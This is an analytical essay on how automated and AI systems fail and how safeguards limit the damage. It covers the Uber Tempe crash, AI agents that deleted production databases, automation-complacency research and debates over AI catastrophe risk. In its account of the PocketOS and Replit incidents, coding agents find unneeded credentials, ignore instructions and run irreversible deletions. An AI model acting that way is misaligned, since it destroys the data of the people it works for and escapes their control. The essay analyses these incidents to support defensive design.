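On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was going 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it.

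The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, labels that Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings. The system used an object's past movement to predict its path, but it discarded that history whenever the label changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk (Insurance Journal, 2019).

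The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, because false alarms were common and sudden braking is dangerous too. Uber had also decided that the system shouldn't brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to do that. The operator, who had been looking down toward a phone, looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

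The delay alone may have made a large difference. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 meters per second each second, so a car traveling at 45 mph (about 20 meters per second) needs roughly 29 meters to stop. The car had about 24 meters left when the system detected the danger, so full braking at that moment would still have ended in a collision, but at less than 20 mph. Brian Tefft estimated for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2011 that an average pedestrian has a 10% risk of death at 23 mph and a 50% risk at 42 mph. By these figures, immediate braking would have cut the risk from a little under half to below 10%, even though the system had misclassified Herzberg for more than four seconds.

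The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned it off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements for the investigators. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the deadly Uber self-driving car crash, and Uber's poor management of risk as a contributing factor. It noted that people expect failures from a system still in development, and that how dangerous those failures are depends on the other safeguards around it. Earlier incidents support this. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but in one incident a car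 drove into a post in a bicycle lane, and in another the operator took over to avoid a head-on crash.

### Speed, reach and copies

The deletions suggest a simple estimate of permanent loss:

permanent loss = min(R, v × t) × (1 − c)

R is the number of items the system's permissions allow it to damage, v is how many it damages per second, and t is the number of seconds before someone stops it. The system damages R or v × t items, whichever is smaller. The last term, c, is the share of those items that someone can restore from copies.

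Speed can make a mistake worse because more damage is done before anyone can stop it. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* (2026) describes a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only evidence is a Reddit post that its writer later deleted, but the speed is believable. An agent deleting 468 files per second would delete about 4,700 before a person stopped it ten seconds later. Someone deleting one file per second by hand would have deleted ten in that time. To limit the agent to ten files, the person would have to stop it within about a fiftieth of a second.

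At PocketOS, one command deleted everything, so nobody could have stopped the agent halfway. A safeguard had to work either before the command ran or afterwards. The table changes one part of the PocketOS case at a time, but in every row the agent makes the same mistake and tries to delete the same volume.

| What changes | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| The volume holds only test data | PocketOS rebuilds its test system, and its customers notice nothing |
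| The token can only manage domains | Railway refuses the command, and the agent has to stop or find another token |
| Railway asks a person to approve the deletion | Crane can refuse, if Crane reads the request carefully |
| The deletion takes an hour to complete | Crane's message after ten minutes could save most of the data |
| PocketOS can undo the deletion for 48 hours | The company restores its data soon after noticing the loss |
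| Railway has no offsite copy | Three months of bookings are gone permanently |
| Rental companies print the next day's bookings | Customers get their cars on Saturday while PocketOS waits for its data |

Railway's dashboard already let people undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API didn't. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume through the API and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that API deletions, unlike those made in the dashboard, were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API. The delay wouldn't have improved accuracy, but the agent's mistake would have done much less damage.

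The printed bookings in the last row make rental counters less dependent on the booking database. The formula counts only lost records, but most of the harm at PocketOS happened at the counters that needed those records. It also leaves out how long recovery takes. If all the data is recovered after two days, c is 1 and the permanent loss is zero, which omits the harm to customers who needed cars before then. In Tempe, nothing could be restored, so only earlier or harder braking could have helped.

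A rule in the agent's instructions is less reliable than a limit on its permissions. Suppose an agent would attempt a destructive command in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a written rule prevents 99% of those attempts. Over 100,000 tasks, we should still expect one deletion. An access token without delete permission would block that one too, unless the agent found another token that had it. Crane calls written rules "advisory, not enforcing". Better models may follow their instructions more often, but each remaining failure does as much damage as before.

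Extra copies help only if they don't all fail together. If each of three copies has an independent 5% chance of being unusable, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If there is also a 2% chance of a single event that destroys all three, such as a command that erases a volume along with the backups inside it, the chance of total loss rises to about 2%. A fourth copy in the same place would hardly lower that, and would help far more if it were somewhere the agent can't reach.

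### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. The parts of such a system can affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to pause or find a substitute. Complexity lets small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands what is happening.

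Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve was closed. Readings from other instruments led them to think there was too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling. The valve, the light and the operators' training each had a fairly ordinary flaw, but together these flaws led to a partial meltdown. Perrow noted that a university is also complex but is loosely coupled. If a class clashes with a meeting, people have time to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled but simpler, so engineers can foresee more of the ways it might fail.

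Adding a component can create failures that no part would cause alone, because the new part can interact with all the old ones. Five components have 10 possible pairs, and 10 components have 45. Most pairs never cause trouble, but nobody can test every combination under every condition. Adding a safety device carries the same risk. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

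*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. It argues that AI systems are already complex and will become more tightly coupled as more of them act on one another's outputs, so a normal accident will eventually happen.

PocketOS fits the complexity part of the theory well. A powerful token in a file does nothing until someone uses it. An API that executes every valid command immediately is convenient for the scripts Abdelwahab describes, because the people who write them know in advance what each command will do. An agent that looks for ways around an obstacle is often useful. Together, these three things allowed a credential problem in a test system to lead to the deletion of live data. The coupling was also tight, since nothing came between the command and the deletion.

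But this accident was avoidable. Security engineers have long advised companies to give each program only the permissions it needs, and to keep backups away from the original. Railway's staff already knew that API deletions had no undo. Nobody seems to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, but a safeguard can contain a whole class of accidents without anyone predicting each one. A narrower token would have blocked this deletion, as well as one by a thief or a careless employee.

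Before the Tempe crash, Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's own, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction between safety features. Turning off the braking left the car dependent on a single operator, and people who supervise automation tend to stop paying close attention. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving, so the conflict was a solvable engineering problem. The NTSB also found that Uber had anticipated the risks of its system's limitations but hadn't managed them adequately, which points to poor management more than to an inevitable accident.

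The other cases fit less well. According to TV4, somebody deleted the files and the backup didn't work, which is two ordinary failures in a row. Replit's agent ignored instructions and had access to the wrong database, and separating the databases is a standard fix. Excel's gene errors come from an unplanned interaction between its date recognition and the names scientists gave to genes. That interaction has affected thousands of papers without causing a disaster, because scientists usually have time to find and correct a wrong gene name.

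In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that very few accidents meet Perrow's definition of a normal accident, and that there is no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. Without a measure, it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. They credited constant training and a culture in which even junior staff could stop an operation. An AI agent that deletes a database in nine seconds leaves nobody time to stop it, so this safeguard would work only if the software itself imposed a pause.

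The theory is more useful for choosing safeguards than for predicting that accidents must happen. Narrowing an access token's permissions removes a connection without adding a component, so it makes the system simpler. A 48-hour undo window loosens the coupling. An offsite backup adds a component, but one with few links to the rest of the system. A second AI model that approves the first one's commands adds more complexity. If it misses a tenth of bad commands and its errors are independent of the first model's, it cuts accidents by 90%. But if both models rely on the same file, which mislabels a live volume as a test volume, the second will approve the deletion, and the people who depend on its approval may have stopped checking commands themselves.

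## What happens to people who rely on a system when it fails

Companies often keep a person in charge of an automated system to catch its mistakes. This only works if the person is ready to take over. A system that rarely fails makes that less likely, because the person has little reason to check it, gradually loses track of what it is doing, and gets no practice doing the work by hand. Uber's operator in Tempe, for example, looked up about a second before the crash.

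### Why people miss failures

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a lecture for NASA on the psychology of automation, Wickens (2021) describes three ways people fail to cope when an automated system breaks down. They may not notice that anything is wrong, because they have stopped looking at the instruments. They may notice but not understand the problem, partly because people remember their own actions better than actions they only watched. Or they may understand it but no longer have the skill to fix it, like someone who has forgotten long division after years of using a calculator.

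Researchers call it "complacency" when people stop monitoring a machine and "automation bias" when people follow its recommendations without looking at the data behind them, according to slides from the National Academies. For example, a complacent pilot misses a wrong reading on a dial, while a pilot with automation bias follows a wrong instruction without looking at the dial.

As a system becomes more reliable, the people who check it get less practice at catching its mistakes. A clerk who reviews 50 automated decisions a day will see about five mistakes a day if the system is wrong one time in ten. If it's wrong one time in 10,000, the clerk will see a mistake about once every 200 working days, and may have forgotten by then what one looks like.

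Wickens describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robot arm past obstacles. They did this by hand, with an orange line on the screen that showed the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. After they had practiced for several hours, the system worked without a fault for six trials. On the seventh, it received the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning for nearby hazards failed too.

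People were fastest and most accurate with the autopilot on the normal trials, but on the seventh trial the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often when they were using it. The line alone improved performance on normal trials and worsened it very little when the line was wrong. People who had only the line still had to steer, so they were watching the arm as it approached the table.

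### More automation, harder falls

The robot arm experiment compares degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task a machine does in place of a person. Researchers divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. It can also do more or less within a stage. It might list several treatments, or choose one and go ahead unless the doctor objects.

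A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. Researchers can use this definition to tell that one system is more automated than another, but not by how much. They also can't rank a system that fully automates diagnosis against one that helps only a little with both diagnosis and the choice of treatment.

More automation is expected to improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Its researchers, including Wickens and Onnasch, restate and defend its findings in a later reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation).

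Few of the 18 experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people did, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Leaving out a correction for ties, the formula is:

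τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people do best with high, next best with low and worst with medium. People do better with more automation in two of the three pairs (high versus low and high versus medium) and worse in the third (medium versus low), so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse.

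These are the averages across the experiments that measured each outcome:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

If there were no ties, +0.509 would mean that the more automated condition did better in about three pairs out of four, and −0.337 would mean that it did worse after a breakdown in about two out of three. The averages support the lumberjack effect, but the evidence that more automation helps is much stronger than the evidence that it hurts after a breakdown. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made performance worse. A one-sided test for this harm gave a p-value of 0.03, but the more common two-sided test would give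 about 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance.

An engineer also can't use tau to decide whether more automation is worth having. Suppose the automation saves two minutes on every normal case but adds ten hours of work whenever the machine fails. It saves time overall only if failures are rarer than about one in 300 cases. The engineer needs the sizes of both effects to work this out, but a ranking gives only their directions.

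### The line between analysis and action

The researchers found that the drawbacks become serious when a system goes from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this line, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, a far stronger trade-off than in the full set. They argue that people who still choose the actions have to keep track of what is going on, so they can carry on when the machine stops. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a takeover would be critical.

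This explanation is plausible, and the robot arm experiment fits it, but −0.90 is weak evidence. It seems to come from only two experiments, with taus of −0.816 and −1, because the other four have no result for performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. They found the line by searching the results for patterns, so it needs a test on new data.

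### The dispute over real control rooms

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that results from students with a few hours of training tell designers little about a power plant or a cockpit. They pulled out the four experiments with other participants:

| Participants | Automation working | After a breakdown | Awareness |
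|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task | −0.816 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little sign of the lumberjack effect in complex work. The table undermines the claim that more automation reliably helps experienced people in normal conditions, since only the pilots clearly benefited. It provides much less evidence about failures, because only the controllers' experiment has a result for a breakdown. One experiment also had only six participants and another had three in each condition, so they could have missed even a fairly large effect.

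*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a later, more realistic test. Licensed nuclear power plant crews worked in a full control room simulator, following operating procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. While they worked, a pressure relief valve stuck open. More automation didn't reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at dealing with the fault. Their awareness of the situation rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

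In their reply, Wickens and colleagues argue that this wasn't a proper test, because the valve failed rather than the computer. A computer that helps people deal with faults may well make them better at it while it works. To test the lumberjack effect, the computer would have to become unavailable or recommend a wrong step. This is their best objection, but it isn't complete. The crews did have to work out what to do next, because the computer couldn't continue the procedure past the stuck valve, though it never misled them.

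They also doubt the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The score may therefore reflect training as much as attention, and it can't show what operators knew when the valve stuck.

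Wickens and colleagues add that the study had only eight crews and no measure of normal performance. The operators felt more out of touch with the process at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. This is some evidence for the effect, but crews might feel the same way about any unfamiliar tool.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They have a good answer to the concern about the number of crews. A reanalysis that added two more scenarios had a 94% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, and it still found no sign that automation affected response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). However, more data can't make up for the fact that the computer never failed.

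The critics' other argument comes from accident records. In a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, 58% involved crews who had lost track of what was happening. This shows that experienced people can lose track outside a laboratory, but not that more automation makes this more likely, because the list leaves out flights on which automation failed and the crew coped.

Wickens reports an experiment in which 48 people who had worked in air traffic control used a tool that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The tool worked perfectly for several sessions, then gave advice that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Performance dropped sharply at this first failure, despite the participants' experience. It dropped much less among the half who also had a display of the aircraft's heights, which the normal radar screen doesn't show as a picture. The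 experiment shows that people cope better when they can see the information the tool is using, but it can't settle whether the degree of automation matters, because it didn't include a failure of a less automated tool.

The nuclear crews may have coped well for a similar reason, or because a relief valve stuck in every scenario and they had come to expect it after the first. People are usually worst at catching the first failure, which in a real control room may be the only one a crew ever meets.

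The evidence for the trade-off is reasonable in people with a few hours of training, but nobody has yet properly tested it on experienced crews whose automation fails without warning.

### When the machine gives wrong advice

The meta-analysis included performance after a failure only when the automation stopped completely and people had to take over. Modern AI often fails by giving a plausible wrong answer instead, so the user gets no signal to take over.

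In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and resilience researcher David Woods describe testing this kind of failure with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. A good rating was high for patients who turned out to need emergency care and low for the others.

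Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The drop can exceed 100% because the researchers measured changes against how well people told emergencies from other patients without AI. If people working alone rated emergencies four points higher than other patients, a 100% drop is a shift of four points in the wrong direction, enough to erase the difference.

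The AI could still have done more good than harm overall, even though the loss was nearly twice the gain. At the midpoint of each range, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, the AI would improve the average rating as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. Errors in the misleading cases might do more harm, because a nurse might leave a dying patient alone. If each point of error did ten times as much harm in those cases, the limit would fall to about 5%. Both limits are rough, since most predictions lie somewhere between the best and the worst.

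The algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants assessed easily by themselves. When it was wrong about these patients, participants consistently followed it and mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. This is especially worrying because a hospital might expect its nurses to catch such errors. We can't assume that people will correct an AI system's mistakes just because they find the task easy by themselves.

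Participants could see the patient's vital signs and test results in every condition, so they had the evidence to overrule the AI, but neither that evidence nor the notes helped much. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overrode any effect the notes had. This seems to conflict with the air traffic experiment, where more information helped a lot. One difference is that the controllers' display gave them information they otherwise lacked, while the notes pointed to data the nurses already had on the screen.

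DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that gave AI recommendations to primary care physicians and laypeople as they looked at medical images. In some situations, adding an explanation did more harm than good. A fluent argument may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Nearly all the participants in the nurse experiment were students, mostly undergraduates, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects people. Participants also worked from a screen and couldn't walk over to the patient or ask a colleague. Still, Ohio State University says the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. In the 2023 experiment with management consultants, AI made some of their work worse, which also suggests that experience doesn't fully protect people.

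*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a 2025 survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The nurses who were most tired of alerts were also the most inclined to override them. About 27% of the nurses tended to trust AI too much, 41% had balanced trust and 32% resisted it. Warning all nurses to be more skeptical might therefore help those who trust AI too much but lead those who resist it to ignore correct alerts even more often.

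Nurses in the survey reported what they intended to do, and people can badly misjudge their own work with AI. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but because the developers were wrong about their own speed, it is better to measure what people do than to ask them.

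### Agents without a supervisor

A coding agent that works overnight is well past the line between analysis and action, because it chooses what to do and does it, often with nobody watching. The trend in the meta-analysis doesn't establish that full automation fails worst of all, since the experiments measured how well people took over and none included a condition in which nobody could. The harm from an unsupervised agent depends on what it does before someone finds out and how much of that they can undo, as in the database deletions.

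The experiments do help with a related question, which is how much safety a company gives up when it removes the supervisor. The share of tasks with an uncaught mistake is:

uncaught mistakes = failure rate × (1 − share the supervisor catches)

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of its tasks. An attentive supervisor who catches 90% of these mistakes lets them through in 0.2% of tasks, while a complacent one who catches half lets them through in 1%. An unsupervised agent would need to make a tenth as many mistakes to be as safe as the agent with the attentive supervisor, but only half as many to be as safe as the one with the complacent supervisor. A company that has never measured what share of mistakes its supervisors catch doesn't know which comparison applies, and may think its supervised system is five times safer than it is.

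Many companies have agents ask for approval before risky actions. If the explanation for the line between analysis and action is right, people are less aware when they approve an action than when they choose it. After 200 sensible requests, a person may approve the next one without reading it. The company could instead ask the person to decide what to do before seeing the agent's proposal, which would keep them in practice and make disagreements easy to spot. This would lose much of the time the agent saves, so it makes most sense for rare, irreversible actions. The nurse experiment didn't test this arrangement.

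People depend on an agent's work even if nobody supervises it. The rental staff who relied on PocketOS noticed the failure immediately because the records were missing. If the agent had changed the bookings to plausible but wrong dates, the staff might not have noticed until customers came for cars that weren't there.

Loss of skill could be the most serious problem with unsupervised agents, and short experiments can't measure it. If an agent handles all of an airline's refunds for three years, the employees who knew how to handle unusual cases may have left or forgotten how. The airline could then shut the agent down within seconds of a failure and still have nobody who can do the work.

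## Whether failures do more harm as systems become more capable

An airline that trusts an AI agent with refunds may next let it change bookings, and later schedule crews. At each step, one mistake can do more damage. More capable AI could therefore cause more harm when it fails, even if it fails less often.

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, collected reported failures of AI systems and predicted that both their frequency and seriousness "will steadily increase". Yampolskiy expects failures of narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to do moderate harm, comparable to computer security failures. But a single failure of a system far more intelligent than people might cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Safety would then require zero failures, which Yampolskiy considers unachievable because every security system eventually fails.

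A list of past failures can't test this prediction by itself, because it leaves out the times the systems worked. "Frequency" is also ambiguous, since failures per year can rise while failures per use fall.

### Rarer failures, more harm

Suppose a new generation of agents fails a tenth as often as the old one, but people use it a hundred times as much and each failure does ten times the damage. Multiplying the changes in use, failure rate and severity gives the change in expected harm:

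100 × 1/10 × 10 = 100

Expected harm rises a hundredfold, entirely because the system is used more. The risk per use stays the same because the lower failure rate cancels out the greater severity of each failure.

Total harm falls only under this condition:

factor by which the failure rate falls > growth in uses × growth in severity

In the example, the failure rate would have to fall more than a thousandfold. If use doubles and severity grows by half every year, the failure rate has to fall to less than a third of its previous level each year (2 × 1.5 = 3).

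Total harm can rise without leaving people worse off, because a hundred times as many uses should also bring more benefits. Harm per use is the better guide to whether a company should use an agent. Total harm matters more to hospitals and insurers, who deal with all the failures, and to people injured by systems they never chose to use.

Average severity can also rise when no failure has become worse. Suppose a system has 100 failures a year: 90 do 1 unit of harm each, and 10 do 100 units each. The total is 1,090 units and the average is about 11. If the developers fix all the minor failures, the average rises to 100, but the total falls to 1,000. Someone who looked only at the average would think the system had become about nine times as dangerous.

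### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further and argue that making failures rarer could increase the harm. They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks for chalk, which would help them get higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could be fatal, so we shouldn't hand over the chalk.

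Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen eventually.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

The argument concludes that we shouldn't take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion is highly implausible, and they challenge anyone who rejects it to say which premise they reject. The argument doesn't require certainty about how bad each failure will be. A climber could land on spikes or pillows, as long as a higher fall is worse on average.

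In this argument, a "failure" is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The crash in Tempe and the deleted databases fall far below that threshold, so the argument isn't a reason to let agents delete small databases. The argument also doesn't apply to measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

### Whether the first failure stops the climb

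The argument compares only first failures, and how much this matters depends on what happens after them. Suppose, for example, that the harm a failure would do doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 16 in the fifth. The table compares three levels of safety, each with a constant chance of failure per year.

| | 50% a year | 25% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in five years | 97% | 76% | 23% |
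| Expected harm if the first failure ends development | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Expected harm if development continues regardless | 15.5 | 7.8 | 1.6 |

If the first failure ends development, cutting the yearly risk from 50% to 25% increases expected harm from 2.5 to 3.3. Failure becomes less likely each year, but it comes later and does more damage, as Cappelen and colleagues describe. If development continues after a failure, the same cut halves expected harm, because an early failure adds to the total without preventing later harm.

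Cappelen and colleagues discuss this problem under "holism", the view that we should consider all the consequences, not only the first disaster. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first disaster is the attack on the town, which is fifteen times as deadly, but we still save 2,000 lives.

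They reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters are inevitable. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures might also bring the final disaster forward, if AI that seems safe attracts more funding and develops faster. Both possibilities make the conclusion depend on how people react to a first disaster. They admit that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

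So far, accidents have led to repairs but haven't stopped development. Railway added an undo delay after the PocketOS deletion, but another agent destroyed a live database less than three months later. These accidents were far smaller than the disasters in the argument, and 10,000 deaths might well cause a much stronger reaction. Still, anyone who wants to withhold safety measures needs a reason to think an early disaster would stop development.

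Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb. This argument holds for a climber, who starts again from the ground after each fall, but AI developers keep their models and methods after an accident, so their next failure starts from roughly the same level of capability.

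A third argument is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble, because an AI system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. They seem right about a catastrophe that kills everyone, since no later benefit could make up for it. Their answer is weaker for failures people can recover from, such as airplane crashes. Maintenance checklists may have helped make larger planes and deadlier crashes possible, but Cappelen and colleagues accept that mass air travel was worth it.

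### Making failures rarer or milder

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. A constant 5% chance of failure per year compounds to more than 99% over a century. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing stays below 20%.

Even that may not be enough to reduce expected harm. If the harm from a failure doubles each year while the chance of failure halves, expected harm stays the same. It falls only if the chance of failure falls faster than the potential harm grows, which is the same condition as in the arithmetic above with the amount of use held constant.

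Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up with capability. The first, which they call "bottlenecking", is that every safeguard depends on people who write code and enforce rules, or on devices that cut the power, all of which sometimes fail. If the people who install a safeguard make a mistake one time in 10,000, a better design won't lower the failure rate below that. Adding a second safeguard could, if it fails independently of the first.

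The second is a "perfection barrier". Getting something exactly right becomes harder as the margin for error shrinks, but a random action can still do a lot of damage. This is plausible for a safeguard that must judge every action correctly, but cruder safeguards need less precision. For example, an access token without delete permission blocks both sensible and disastrous deletions.

The third is "equilibrium fluctuation". AI could help build safeguards as well as cause harm, but even if the two stay balanced on average, harm will sometimes outpace the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually win, but one lapse is enough for a disaster, and a later lapse does more damage. These are reasons for concern, but the paper doesn't measure how fast safety or potential harm is growing.

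Other critics accept that failures will happen but want to reduce the damage. Cappelen and colleagues call this "mitigation" and object that damage is much easier to cause than to undo. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but canceling it out takes precise work, and some harms, such as death, can't be undone at all.

They also warn that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable. In the five-year example, a failure that is certain to come in year three does 4 units of harm. If it is equally likely to come in year one or year five, the average timing is the same but the expected harm is 8.5, because the late failure is much worse. The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't clear why a typical mitigation would spread failures out like this. For example, a delay that lets a customer undo a deletion has no obvious effect on when an agent makes its next mistake.

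The paper's most important concession is that handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab to slow down. The fall may start higher up but do less damage, so the second premise no longer clearly holds. If the measure in the table that cuts the yearly risk from 50% to 25% also halves the damage of each failure, expected harm is about 1.6 rather than 2.5, even if the first failure ends development.

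The argument also assumes that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails, but some, such as pausing development or limiting what an agent can access, keep it less powerful. Damage may have a maximum, too. Cappelen and colleagues concede that once AI is powerful enough to do the greatest possible damage when it fails, more power doesn't make the failure worse.

Making a system safer can increase expected harm if people respond by giving it more control. Suppose a filter halves an agent's failure rate, and its owner then gives it control of ten times as much data. If each mistake could then do ten times the damage, expected harm would rise fivefold. The filter would have been worth installing if the owner had not expanded the agent's access.

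The debate has since moved to whether very powerful AI would destroy humanity at all. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine an argument that it would, and the ways humanity might survive. Svarc replied in December 2025 that they hadn't shown that extremely powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with people. If Svarc is right, the climber argument is also weaker, because it loses one of the main reasons to think a huge disaster is certain.

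### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to spread. They argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from how people deploy it. A more capable model in a laboratory doesn't harm anyone until a person or company uses it.

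"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slow where mistakes can do serious harm. One example it gives is the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

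Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards that don't depend on the model being right. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something breaks. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a preset limit. Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers this way, following a sudden crash in 2010 in which automated trading may have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend giving programs only the access they need and making sure people can reverse the programs' actions. They are less keen on having a person approve every action, because the person either slows everything down or approves actions without checking them.

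This view fits the PocketOS deletion, which a narrower access token would have blocked. Applied to the climber argument, the view implies that AI can grow more capable without its failures doing more harm, as long as companies don't give it more to damage.

But capability can also affect access. The PocketOS agent had to search for that token, and a less resourceful one might have stopped at the first error message. As agents get better at working around obstacles, companies have to be more careful to remove every route to their important data.

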